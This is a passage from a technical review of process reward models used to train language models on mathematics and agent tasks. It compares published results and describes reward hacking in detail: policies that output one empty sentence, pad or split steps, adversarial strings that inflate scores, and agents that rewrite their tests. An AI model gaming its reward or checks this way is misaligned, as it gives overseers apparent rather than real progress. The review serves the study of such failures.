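| Minerva Math | 36.8% | 37.1% | +0.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.8% | 44.1% | +2.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | −3.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0% | 82.5% | +22.5 |
| Average | 48.3% | 53.3% | +5.0 |

The AMC test has 40 problems, so the policy solved 33 instead of 24. Those nine problems account for 4.5 points of the five-point gain, and the average gain on the other four benchmarks is 0.6 points. A model with a true accuracy of 70% could easily score between 55% and 85% on 40 problems. Cheng and colleagues also saved each policy every 50 updates and reported the best version, which favours lucky results on small tests.

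The results for the other two policies are less dramatic but more even. The combined reward beat the answer check by 2.7 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B, where it gained 4 to 5 points on four of the five benchmarks. The records for Qwen2.5-7B are also in some doubt. The main results list five benchmark scores for training on the PRM alone, and an appendix lists exactly the same scores for a run that included checked answers, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

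Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) also tested PURE in *Linking Process to Outcome*, with the same base model and a larger set of training problems. PURE with checked answers scored 70.0% on the AMC test, compared with 62.5% for the answer check alone, a gap of three problems. The average gain over the five benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used was 2.3 points, which seems a fairer estimate of the benefit than five points.

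PURE's combined run used a tenth as many checked answers as the run it beat, an advantage the comparison leaves out. PURE also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But its PRM was trained on the human step labels in PRM800K, so the human effort went into training the PRM instead of checking answers.

### Changing the style and changing the logic

Cheng and colleagues found hacks while trying to train better policies, but Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) looked for them deliberately in *Reward Under Attack*. Their three tests put increasing pressure on a scorer, first by editing existing solutions, then by searching for text that raises the score, and finally by training a policy.

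In the first test, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits changed only the wording or order and should not affect the score. The other four broke the link between the question and the solution, or inserted a false assumption. The table gives the average change in score for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. Both use a scale from 0 to 1.

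| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style had little effect on either PRM's scores, an improvement on older reward models that favoured long answers. Broken logic affected the scores much less consistently. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question, such as a solution about a man's walk to work with a question about the length of a rope, lowered the average score by only 0.32 for one PRM and 0.20 for the other. These averages somewhat understate the PRMs' sensitivity, because solutions that already had low scores could not fall much further.

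The details are uncertain because the paper's text and table conflict. The text describes Skywork as reliably detecting swapped questions and Qwen as missing them, but the table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen. The general finding holds either way. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen, whose score fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers no longer matched.

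### Strings that raise the score

In the second test, Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American math competition. They used the PRM's gradients to search for a string of up to 100 tokens that would raise the solutions' average score. They then added the same string to eight flawed solutions to problems from the following year's competition.

| Scorer | New solutions, no string | New solutions, 100-token string |
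|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". They greatly raised the smallest scorer's score, barely changed the larger Skywork model's, and lowered the Qwen model's. Even on the eight solutions used for the search, the best string gave a lower Qwen score than no string.

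Some of this difference comes from how Tiwari and colleagues combined the step scores. For Skywork, they used only the last score and put the string at the end, where it could affect that score directly. For Qwen, they used the minimum score and put the string before the solution. An extra step cannot raise a minimum, so the string had to change how the PRM scored a later mistake. The results show that one small scorer was highly vulnerable to a search for strings and that two larger ones resisted it, which is a narrower claim than the paper's general warning that leading PRMs are exploitable in this way.

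The Qwen scorer resisted this search but was still vulnerable in the third test, where the policy could replace the whole solution instead of adding a string to it.

### Training on the score alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only PRM scores as the reward. With the small Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to 0. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

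The sentence is the clearest example of the incentive created by scoring a solution by its lowest step score. It contains no error because it makes no mathematical claim, and since it is the whole solution, its score is also the lowest score.

The Skywork policy wrote long, elaborate and wrong solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the policy's solutions to the AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average score on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

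The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing, but accuracy hardly improved, so it isn't good evidence of better reasoning. Much of it may reflect content that looked good to the scorer but was wrong. The 43% that rephrasing removed contrasts with the first test, in which rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the larger Skywork scorer's rating by only 0.02 on average. The two tests used scorers of different sizes, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the idea that a PRM can ignore style in ordinary solutions and still respond strongly to it in the unusual ones that a policy learns to write.

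The runs show how easily a policy can satisfy these PRMs without solving problems, but two serious limits prevent them from showing how much damage the same PRMs would do in a normal training set-up. First, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solves almost no AIME problems, so accuracy had little room to fall, and even a perfect PRM might not have raised it much. Second, the reward didn't include an answer check. Most developers who use a PRM on problems with known answers would include one, and it would have given the empty sentence no reward.

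### Policies with more to lose

Later experiments fill part of this gap by starting with policies that could already solve many of their test problems. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started at about 53% accuracy, in separate runs on the scores of three PRMs, without checking final answers. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 updates. Accuracy fell to 2.2% with the 1.5-billion-parameter ReasonFlux PRM and to 0.0% with the 7-billion-parameter version. With the third PRM, from Cheng and colleagues, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by update 20, then fell to 0.0% around update 40. Training with the same PRM had lasted 270 updates in Cheng and colleagues' own experiments.

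*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared a supervised scorer with one trained without step labels, using each as a reward for training. Both had 14 billion parameters, the most in this group of experiments. With the supervised scorer, a Qwen2.5-7B policy collapsed to empty answers near iteration 30. Policies took longer to hack the unsupervised scorer, but eventually did. Another PRM in the same comparison led the policy to write one-step answers. Cheng and colleagues, a separate team, had already described both empty and one-step answers with different scorers.

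In that paper, though, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the unsupervised scorer gave 4 points higher accuracy than training on checked answers. As with PURE, training on a PRM could improve the policy before reward hacking began.

Overly long solutions remain as common a failure as overly short ones. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from two kinds of PRM and measured how much each solution repeated itself. The reward rose quickly and the solutions grew longer, but repetition neared the maximum score and accuracy fell.

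*PAPO* (2026) is a discouraging case for Cheng and colleagues' hope that generative PRMs might be harder to fool. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on a language model judge's ratings of its reasoning, with no reward for right answers. By update 1,000, accuracy on OlympiadBench was 2.4%. In a small sample, the model's solutions to harder problems were two to three times as long as those from a run trained on outcomes, and they drifted off the subject. But they stayed neatly formatted and full of mathematical language, which the judge rated highly.

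All of these policies have at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A more capable policy would produce correct answers more often, but it might also find flaws in a scorer faster.

### How this differs from whole-answer reward models

Developers knew about this problem long before they trained policies on PRMs. Reward models that score a whole answer, usually by predicting which of two answers people would prefer, have the same weakness. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that higher scores usually go with better answers early in training, but that superficial features come to dominate the score as the policy moves away from the scorer's training data. Tiwari and colleagues summarize earlier work in which larger reward models delayed the decline in quality but did not prevent it.

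PURE's run on the PRM alone followed this course, with real gains for more than 200 updates and then a collapse. The runs that summed step scores did not follow it, as Gao and colleagues' policy was already well below its starting accuracy after one epoch, and Cheng and colleagues saw a collapse after 25 updates. A whole-answer score can rise only through changes in the answer's content or style, but a sum of step scores can also rise through the number of steps, which a policy can change easily and without limit. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum prevents this, although the policy can then avoid a low score by writing almost nothing.

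Larger whole-answer models delay the decline, but it is less clear whether larger PRMs do. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, the 7-billion-parameter ReasonFlux scorer failed about as quickly as the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the 14-billion-parameter supervised scorer lasted only about 30 iterations. These experiments differ in too many ways to establish a trend, but they provide no evidence that size alone solves the problem.

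### When the answer check is only one voice

Most of the dramatic collapses came from runs with no answer check. The failure Gao and colleagues reported is an important exception. Their reward for a right answer was five times the reward for the best possible step, but the policy accumulated step rewards by writing more than a hundred steps.

More recently, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit video by calling software tools, combining a step reward with the outcome reward at a fixed weight. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model kept calling tools to gather evidence and ran out of room before delivering an edit in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone. Reducing the step reward's weight to zero during training largely fixed this. The average score on three of the four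 kinds of task was then 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 for the outcome reward alone. On the fourth, the gain over the untrained model was 0.141 instead of 0.050.

Under a fixed mixture of answer and reasoning scores, a wrong answer can still earn a good reward for its reasoning. *H²R* (2026), a method for training on mathematics with hints, measured how often this happens. When its reward added the two scores together, 34.2% of wrong answers received high scores for their reasoning. Accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 45.7% when wrong answers earned nothing. The percentages fit a test of 46 problems, which would make the gap three problems.

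## Experiments that tie step rewards to the verified answer

Adding step scores to the answer check gives a policy two ways to earn reward, and the easier one may not involve solving the problem. Other methods tie the step signal more closely to the answer check by computing each step's credit from checked answers, retraining the scorer on those answers as the policy changes, or restricting what a PRM can do to solutions that fail the check.

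### Resampling from every step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did without a learned scorer. For each step of a training solution, their program feeds the text so far back to the policy, samples nine new completions and records the share that reach the right answer. If V̂ is that share, the step's advantage is

A = V̂(after the step) − V̂(before the step)

and every token in the step gets this advantage. After the last step, the result of the answer check takes the place of V̂. The extra completions serve only to estimate the chance of success, and the policy does not train on them.

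The formula is a truncated return, which can push training in the wrong direction when a PRM's scores differ from the policy's true chance of success. Here the completions come from the current policy, so the estimates are right on average even with one completion per step, though they are noisy when completions are few. In the earlier ten-step example, the faulty step 8 lowered the chance of success from 40% to 5%. With nine completions before the step and nine after it, the estimated drop would average 35 percentage points with a standard error of 18, so the fault would usually be noticeable. The seven sound steps before it raised the chance by only 15 points in total, so their effect would be noticeable only over many solutions.

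In one of the paper's examples, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the problem is to find g(4). The solution's second step is to find f(4) instead of the x for which f(x) = 4. That step gets an advantage of −0.6, and the later steps, which build on the mistake, get 0. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions get −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contains an error or an insight. Most steps in the training solutions had advantages near 0.

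The method has no scorer for the policy to exploit, but it has the same limits as the answer check. If the policy never solves a problem, V̂ is 0 at every step and that problem adds nothing to the update. Bad reasoning that often leads to the right answer still gets credit.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) on GSM8K and MATH. Their baselines included PPO, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. They tuned PPO's settings extensively, then reused them for VinePPO and changed only how it computes advantages. VinePPO reached the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. The table shows the resources it used on MATH.

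| Model | Time per update, PPO | Time per update, VinePPO | Reduction in updates to match PPO's best | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| 7 billion | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent. For the smaller one, nine times fewer updates that each take 4.75 times as long would make training only 1.9 times faster, so the reported factor of 3.0 may be too high. The timings compare VinePPO only with PPO, which has to train a second network. GRPO and RLOO don't need one, and it is still unknown whether VinePPO beats them at equal compute. Each method trained on 64 attempts per problem, but that count leaves out the extra completions that VinePPO generates.

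PPO's second network, the value network, predicts the chance of success from each partial solution. To test these predictions, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true chance from 256 completions per step. The share of the network's predictions within 0.05 of that estimate rose to only 65% over training, while VinePPO's share stayed between 70% and 90%. For most of training, the network did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. A standard measure of its fit looked good throughout training despite these errors.

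This problem may also affect PRMs that predict the same quantity, such as the process advantage verifiers of Setlur and colleagues, because it is easier to learn to predict success well on average than to learn which of two similar steps is better. *TPPO* (2026) returns to value networks and tries to train them better, which would avoid the extra completions.

### Token rewards from two language models

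Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, also started from checked answers but used them to train a scorer. Their method, PRIME, relies on a kind of PRM from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It consists of two language models, a trainable one, πφ, and a fixed reference, πref. Its score for a whole solution y is

r(y) = β · log [ πφ(y) / πref(y) ]

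where β is a scaling constant, 0.05 in PRIME. Training adjusts πφ so that σ(r(y)) moves towards 1 for solutions with right answers and towards 0 for the others. Up to this point the scorer is an ORM, and nobody has labelled any steps.

The finer rewards come from splitting the score, since the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

r_t = β · log [ πφ(y_t | text so far) / πref(y_t | text so far) ]

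This term is the token's implicit reward. If πφ gives a token a probability of 0.6 and πref gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035.

There is a reason to read these terms as progress. Take the start of a solution, let πref complete it in every possible way, and average exp(r/β) over the completions:

Σ πref(rest | start) · [ πφ(start) · πφ(rest | start) ] / [ πref(start) · πref(rest | start) ]
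= [ πφ(start) / πref(start) ] · Σ πφ(rest | start)
= πφ(start) / πref(start)

The last sum is 1 because it covers all possible completions. The total of the token rewards so far is β times the logarithm of the result. This total is therefore a forecast of the final score that gives extra weight to high-scoring completions. Each token's reward is how much it changes the forecast.

However, the identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It makes the token rewards consistent with the score for the whole solution but does not make either accurate. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* trained the scorers on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, then tested them in best-of-N on MATH. Adding step labels to the training data did not improve the results further.

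### The PRIME loop

At the start, the policy, the trainable half of the scorer and the reference are copies of the same fine-tuned model, so every token reward is 0. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. The answer check gives each mathematical solution 1 or 0, and gives each computer program the share of tests that it passes.
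3. A filter keeps problems of medium difficulty, judged by the policy's success rate.
4. The scorer computes a reward for every token.
5. The scorer trains on the same solutions and their checked results.
6. The policy trains on the sum of two advantages. One is the outcome reward minus the average for the other attempts at the problem. The other is the total of the token rewards from that token onwards, after the program has subtracted from each the average token reward in the other attempts.

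The fifth stage defends against reward hacking. If the policy finds wrong solutions that the scorer overrates, they appear in the next batch with a 0 from the answer check, and the scorer learns to rate them lower. Cui and colleagues compared this with a fixed scorer trained beforehand on 500,000 additional examples. The fixed scorer was very good at telling right solutions from wrong ones at first but became less accurate as the policy changed, while the retrained scorers improved. A retrained scorer that began as a copy of the policy's starting model did better than one that began with the extra 500,000 examples, perhaps because the copy had been trained as a scorer only on the policy's own solutions.

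PRIME's filter drops problems on which every attempt fails, so PRIME learns nothing from them. This limits how much it can help with sparse rewards.

### What PRIME gained

The paper's two main figures, a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency and a 6.9% improvement, refer to the reward on training problems. The next table gives the test results after 240 updates, averaged over five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. All runs started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, here without a baseline.

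| Training method | Answer check alone | With PRIME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1% | 41.0% | +2.9 |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% | +3.6 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% | +1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% | +1.7 |

The paper reports an average of 36.9% for RLOO with the answer check alone, which would make the gain 4.1 points, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1%. More than half of the GRPO gain comes from AIME 2024, where the policy solved five of the 30 problems instead of three. Still, PRIME helped with all four methods, which is harder to attribute to chance than a gain with only one.

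PRIME's updates also take longer than RLOO's, 680 seconds instead of 531. In the time RLOO needed for its 240 updates, PRIME would complete about 187. PRIME's test average was 36.5% after 160 updates and 41.0% after 240, so linear interpolation gives about 38% at 187 updates, the same as RLOO. The test results therefore show no clear advantage for PRIME at equal time at this stage, even though it reached any given training reward about twice as fast. PRIME did better in longer runs, leading by 3.7% in a run of 800 updates and by about 4.4% when both methods sampled 16 solutions per problem.

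Cui and colleagues also ran VinePPO on the 1.1-billion-parameter model. After 96 updates, PRIME had reached 18.8% on MATH-500 in 1.2 hours, and VinePPO had reached 18.4% in 13.9 hours. The accuracy gap is only two problems, but VinePPO took more than 11 times as long.

### Where PRIME's gains come from

Cui and colleagues describe their token rewards as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. The running total of these rewards is a potential, but the theorem requires subtracting it at the end of the solution, and PRIME does not. Each attempt therefore keeps a total of r(y), which varies between attempts. Cui and colleagues also argue that a perfectly trained scorer would give every solution its outcome reward plus a constant for the problem. The best policy would then stay the same, but that result depends on the scorer's accuracy rather than on the theorem.

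Let v_t be the running total before token t. Without discounting, the token rewards from t onwards add up to r(y) − v_t. Since v_t depends only on the earlier text, it is a baseline and doesn't affect the average update. Apart from the averages that the program subtracts, PRIME therefore moves the policy in the same average direction as the answer check plus the scorer's verdict on the whole solution would. Splitting that verdict into token rewards can help only by reducing noise in the updates.

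One of the paper's own comparisons fits this account. Its variants of REINFORCE differ only in the multiplier Ψ:

| Multiplier for each token | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| R | 36.0% |
| R − v_t (running total as a baseline) | 36.6% |
| R + r(y) − v_t (token rewards, as in PRIME) | 37.8% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the scorer works better as a source of rewards than as a value network. But the last two rows differ only by r(y), which is the same for every token in a solution, so the larger part of the gain came from judging the whole solution, which any ORM could do. Gao and colleagues had found an ORM useless in training, but theirs stayed fixed while the policy changed. The comparison did not include a run with the multiplier R + r(y), which would show how much the token-level credit adds.

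*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the same log-ratio to agents.

### Protecting the steps before the first error

PRIME adds its token returns to the outcome reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes PURE as combining its PRM scores with verified answers in a similar way. In both methods, a wrong solution can still earn reward for any part the scorer rates highly. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu and colleagues use the PRM only to find the first error in wrong solutions.

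Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO) gives a correct solution the usual reward of 1 at the end. In a wrong solution, the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8 counts as the first error, and the policy receives a reward of 0.5 just before it. Every token before that step then has a return of 0.5, and every later token has a return of 0. To compute advantages, VPPO averages the returns over the tokens of each solution, averages those means over the group, and subtracts the result from each token's return. It does not divide by the standard deviation.

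Suppose a group has eight attempts and the sound opening makes up 40% of each wrong attempt. A wrong attempt then has an average return of 0.2, and the advantages depend on how many attempts succeed.

| Right attempts | Right solutions | Sound openings of wrong solutions | From the first error onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 of 8 | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.60 |

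A group of eight failed attempts now produces an update, and on hard problems the policy learns to keep its sound opening steps. On easier problems, those steps get a small penalty, but less than the steps after them. For a stronger starting model, Liu and colleagues found it better to raise such negative values to 0. A wrong solution can earn at most half as much as a right one, however many steps it has, so extra steps cannot inflate the total without limit, as they can when PRM scores are summed.

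Liu and colleagues had the policy number its steps, and the program split the text at those numbers. When the reward covered the whole sound opening, the policy still learned to exploit it by breaking a large faulty step into many small ones. The first few of these contained no error yet, so they counted as part of the opening and earned reward. Liu and colleagues then left the last part of the opening unrewarded, up to the length of the problem text. This greatly reduced the number of steps, but they chose that length because it worked best, and they acknowledge that it may not suit other settings.

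The experiments used three Qwen3 models, trained on MATH problems and tested on eight mathematics benchmarks, with results averaged over 16 samples per problem. The "Mixed" recipe adds an attempt's average PRM score to its outcome reward. "Share of sound steps" gives a wrong attempt more reward the later its first error comes, but spreads that reward evenly over the attempt.

| Training method | 4B base | 8B base | 4B instruction-tuned |
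|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer check alone | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Mixed | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Share of sound steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO gained between 1.4 and 1.9 points over GRPO, and each update took about 1.1 times as long. Mixed, which also used process scores, did worse than GRPO every time. This is some of the clearest evidence that whether a PRM helps or hurts can depend on how a method uses it.

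VPPO also raised the share of AIME problems that a policy solved at least once in 128 attempts by 2.5 to 6.6 points. This fits the idea that ordinary GRPO discards promising approaches when their first attempts fail. Liu and colleagues support the idea by proving that, in a tree of reasoning steps with few correct paths, the number of samples needed for a solution of H steps falls from roughly 2^H to roughly H. In practice, the benefit depends on how reliably the PRM finds the first error, which is hardest on difficult problems, where the method could help most.

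### Ranking the failures

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses the PRM to compare wrong attempts with one another. Its method, PROGRS, averages each attempt's step scores into a process score, with a deduction where neighbouring steps have very different scores. For wrong attempts, it then subtracts the average process score of all the wrong attempts in the group. It adds a multiple of the result to the GRPO advantage.

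One example problem asks for the maximum of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The policy sets all four variables equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The wrong solution is tidy and has a process score of 0.736. Subtracting the average score of the group's wrong attempts, 0.643, leaves it a bonus of only 0.093. Correct attempts keep their full scores.

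Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that subtracting the average leaves the expected update unchanged, like any baseline. This is a mistake, because the baseline argument requires a sum over all possible solutions. Over the wrong ones alone, the sum is

Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = ∇P(wrong) = −∇P(right)

which is generally not 0. Subtracting an average score of 0.643 from wrong attempts therefore changes the update, adding a push towards right answers. That is a desirable change, but it makes part of the method equivalent to a larger outcome reward. To isolate the PRM's contribution, one would have to compare it with a baseline whose outcome reward had the same total weight.

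The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the baseline was DAPO with the answer check alone. With eight attempts per problem, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on AMC 2023. DAPO scored 69.7% and 52.0% with 16 attempts. The scores are averages over ten seeds, presumably separate training runs, since the tests used greedy decoding, which involves no randomness. Although PROGRS used half as many attempts, these results don't show that it used less compute, because a PRM with 7 billion parameters, several times the policy's size, has to read every solution.

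PROGRS gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't locate errors. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) try to combine token-level credit with a strict limit on when the PRM has any influence. If a group contains both right and wrong attempts, the method is ordinary GRPO. It uses the PRM only when every attempt fails. Each step's reward is then the sum of the PRM scores from that step to the end of the attempt, normalized over all the steps in the group.

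How often training falls back on the PRM depends on the problems. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, every attempt failed on 41.7% of MATH problems and on 79.2% of the harder DAPO-MATH set. One epoch of GRPO lowered these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%. On a set like DAPO-MATH, the PRM would therefore control most of the updates. Yet Agrawal, Liu and Huang found that its scores separated right from wrong solutions poorly on DAPO-MATH, though reasonably well on MATH-500.

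VeriGate's advantages provably stay the same if a change in the policy's style shifts or rescales all the summed rewards for a problem together. But the sums also depend on the number of steps. Suppose a group has two failed attempts, one with 5 steps and one with 20, and the PRM gives every step 0.6. The sums run from 3.0 down to 0.6 in the short attempt and from 12.0 down to 0.6 in the long one, with an overall mean of 5.4. Every step of the short attempt gets a negative advantage, and the first eleven steps of the long attempt get a positive one. The policy therefore has an incentive to write more steps, as it did in the early runs that summed PRM scores ruined, although here the incentive lasts only until the policy begins to solve the problem.

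*VeriGate* reports that average accuracy over six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. It is unclear from the abstract whether these are percentage points or relative gains, which would be much smaller.

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues propose Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which scores each step given that the earlier steps were sound and ties the scores to the final result through the rules of conditional probability. If three steps have a 0.90, 0.95 and 0.50 chance of keeping a sound solution sound, the chance that the whole solution is sound is their product, 0.43. Another step can lower this product or leave it unchanged but never raise it, so adding filler does not improve the score. The researchers report that policies trained with CRM improved steadily and resisted reward hacking,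 even without an answer check.

### Checking every step exactly

All of these PRMs make mistakes, so a disappointing result could mean either that step rewards are a poor idea or that the scorer was bad. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed scorer errors by training small language models on synthetic reasoning problems with known elementary operations. A program could then check each step of a solution against the correct derivation. One of their rewards gave credit for a correct answer only if the whole process was also correct. They found that rewards of this kind reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more faithful to the correct derivation.

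This result supports step checking as a way to stop rewarding right answers that come from bad reasoning, which is a different purpose from that of most of the methods above. A reward that requires every step to be right is a single number at the end of the solution. It gives no credit to the sound steps of a failed attempt, and it is sparser than the answer check. Suppose a policy gets the right answer 20% of the time and a quarter of those solutions contain a wrong step. Its success rate under the stricter reward is 15%, and the chance that a group of eight attempts has no success rises from 17% to 27%.

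In ordinary mathematics, flawed solutions can often be rewarded for reaching the correct answer, as the expert labels in ProcessBench showed. No program can check the steps of these solutions exactly, and using a PRM instead would accept many bad solutions and reject some good ones. Formal proofs are an exception, because systems such as Lean verify each step mechanically.

### Equal compute, repeated runs and larger models

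None of these experiments shows that step rewards improve on the answer check alone at equal compute, over several training runs, and in models with more than 7 billion parameters. Each meets one or two of these three conditions.

VinePPO has the most direct evidence of compute efficiency. It overtook PPO in less time with both models, though PPO is a slower baseline than most developers would choose. The evidence for VPPO is nearly as good. Its updates take 10% longer than GRPO's, but it scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2025 throughout training, so a few more GRPO updates would probably not close the gap. PRIME has a clear advantage in training reward at equal time, but its advantage in test accuracy is uncertain.

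PROGRS, with its ten seeds, has the best evidence that a gain is repeatable, but only for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The 16 seeds that Kazemnejad and colleagues mention are for sampling test answers, as are the 16 samples per problem in the VPPO tests. Averaging over these samples measures one trained policy more precisely but cannot show how much a second training run would differ, which matters when gains are one to three points.

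Two experiments used models with more than 7 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues applied PRIME to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which overtook Qwen's own instruction-tuned version within 16 updates, but they did not train the model on the answer check alone for comparison. VPPO's 8-billion-parameter run included that comparison and gained an average of 1.4 points across eight benchmarks. About 0.9 of those points came from one benchmark, a February 2025 competition on which accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%.

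## Trials with agents that act over many turns

An agent is a language model that acts in an environment, such as a website or a simulated house. It sends an action, reads the result and chooses the next one, so a step is one turn. Researchers often test training methods for agents in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent explores a household described in text and has up to 50 turns to finish a chore, such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet. In WebShop, it has up to 15 turns to find a product that fits an instruction, select the right options and buy it.

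Long attempts make credit assignment harder. An ALFWorld attempt can contain more than 20,000 tokens, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. Early in training, it is also common for every attempt at a task to fail. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight attempts per task from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the first update, all eight failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and on 14 of 16 WebShop tasks.

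An agent's environment provides information that a written solution lacks. If an agent tries to open a door and ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens", no scorer has to judge whether the action worked. These observations are reliable only if the agent can't alter them. Wang and colleagues list cases in which agents rewrote the tests meant to check their work or exploited the logs.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

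Agents often return to the same room or web page. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeated visits to assign credit without a scorer. Their method, GiGPO, collects all the actions that a group of attempts took from the same state and compares what followed:

A = A_attempt + ω · A_step

A_attempt is the usual GRPO advantage, and ω is a weight set to 1. A_step is the return after the action minus the average return after all actions from that state. One version also divides this difference by the standard deviation. A discount factor of 0.95 per turn makes early success worth more than late success.

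Suppose one WebShop attempt opens the wrong product from a results page, goes back, opens the right product and buys it. Another attempt clicks "next page" from the same results page and never succeeds. Without the division, the step advantages are as follows.

| Action from the results page | Discounted return | A_step |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the wrong product | 0.86 | +0.25 |
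| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is right, but choosing the wrong product gets nearly as much credit as choosing the right one because the agent recovered from the mistake. As with an answer check, these errors in credit have to average out over many attempts.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, three times each. On ALFWorld, GiGPO with the division raised the success rate from 72.8% to 86.7% for the smaller model and from 77.6% to 90.8% for the larger one. On WebShop, it rose by 8.2 and 6.7 points, respectively. The comparisons added about half a second to updates that took six minutes, whereas VinePPO needs many extra completions to get similar information.

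GiGPO depends on repeated states. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, partly because untrained agents act in loops. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the method also needs a rule for deciding when two states are equivalent. Writing this rule can be difficult even in a simple environment. The text of a WebShop page does not show which options the agent has selected, so a rule that compares only the text would treat a purchase with the right options and one with the wrong options as the same choice. When every attempt at a task fails, all the returns are 0, so GiGPO has no differences in return to learn from.

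### Asking one question per step

DM-PRM, Fan and colleagues' method, can assign credit even when every attempt fails. After each attempt, it sends a log of actions and observations to Jev 1.13, a closed model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The question for each step is whether it made progress towards completing the task. If p is the probability of "yes", the step's credit is

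c = (p − mean of p) / max(standard deviation of p, 0.1)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all steps of all eight attempts. The training program adds w · c to the step's advantage, where w is 1 for ALFWorld and 0.3 for WebShop.

In the nine ALFWorld groups where every attempt failed in the first update, the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object in 21% of steps. These steps made up 93% of the 10% of steps that received the most credit. The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 updates, averaged over two or three training runs.

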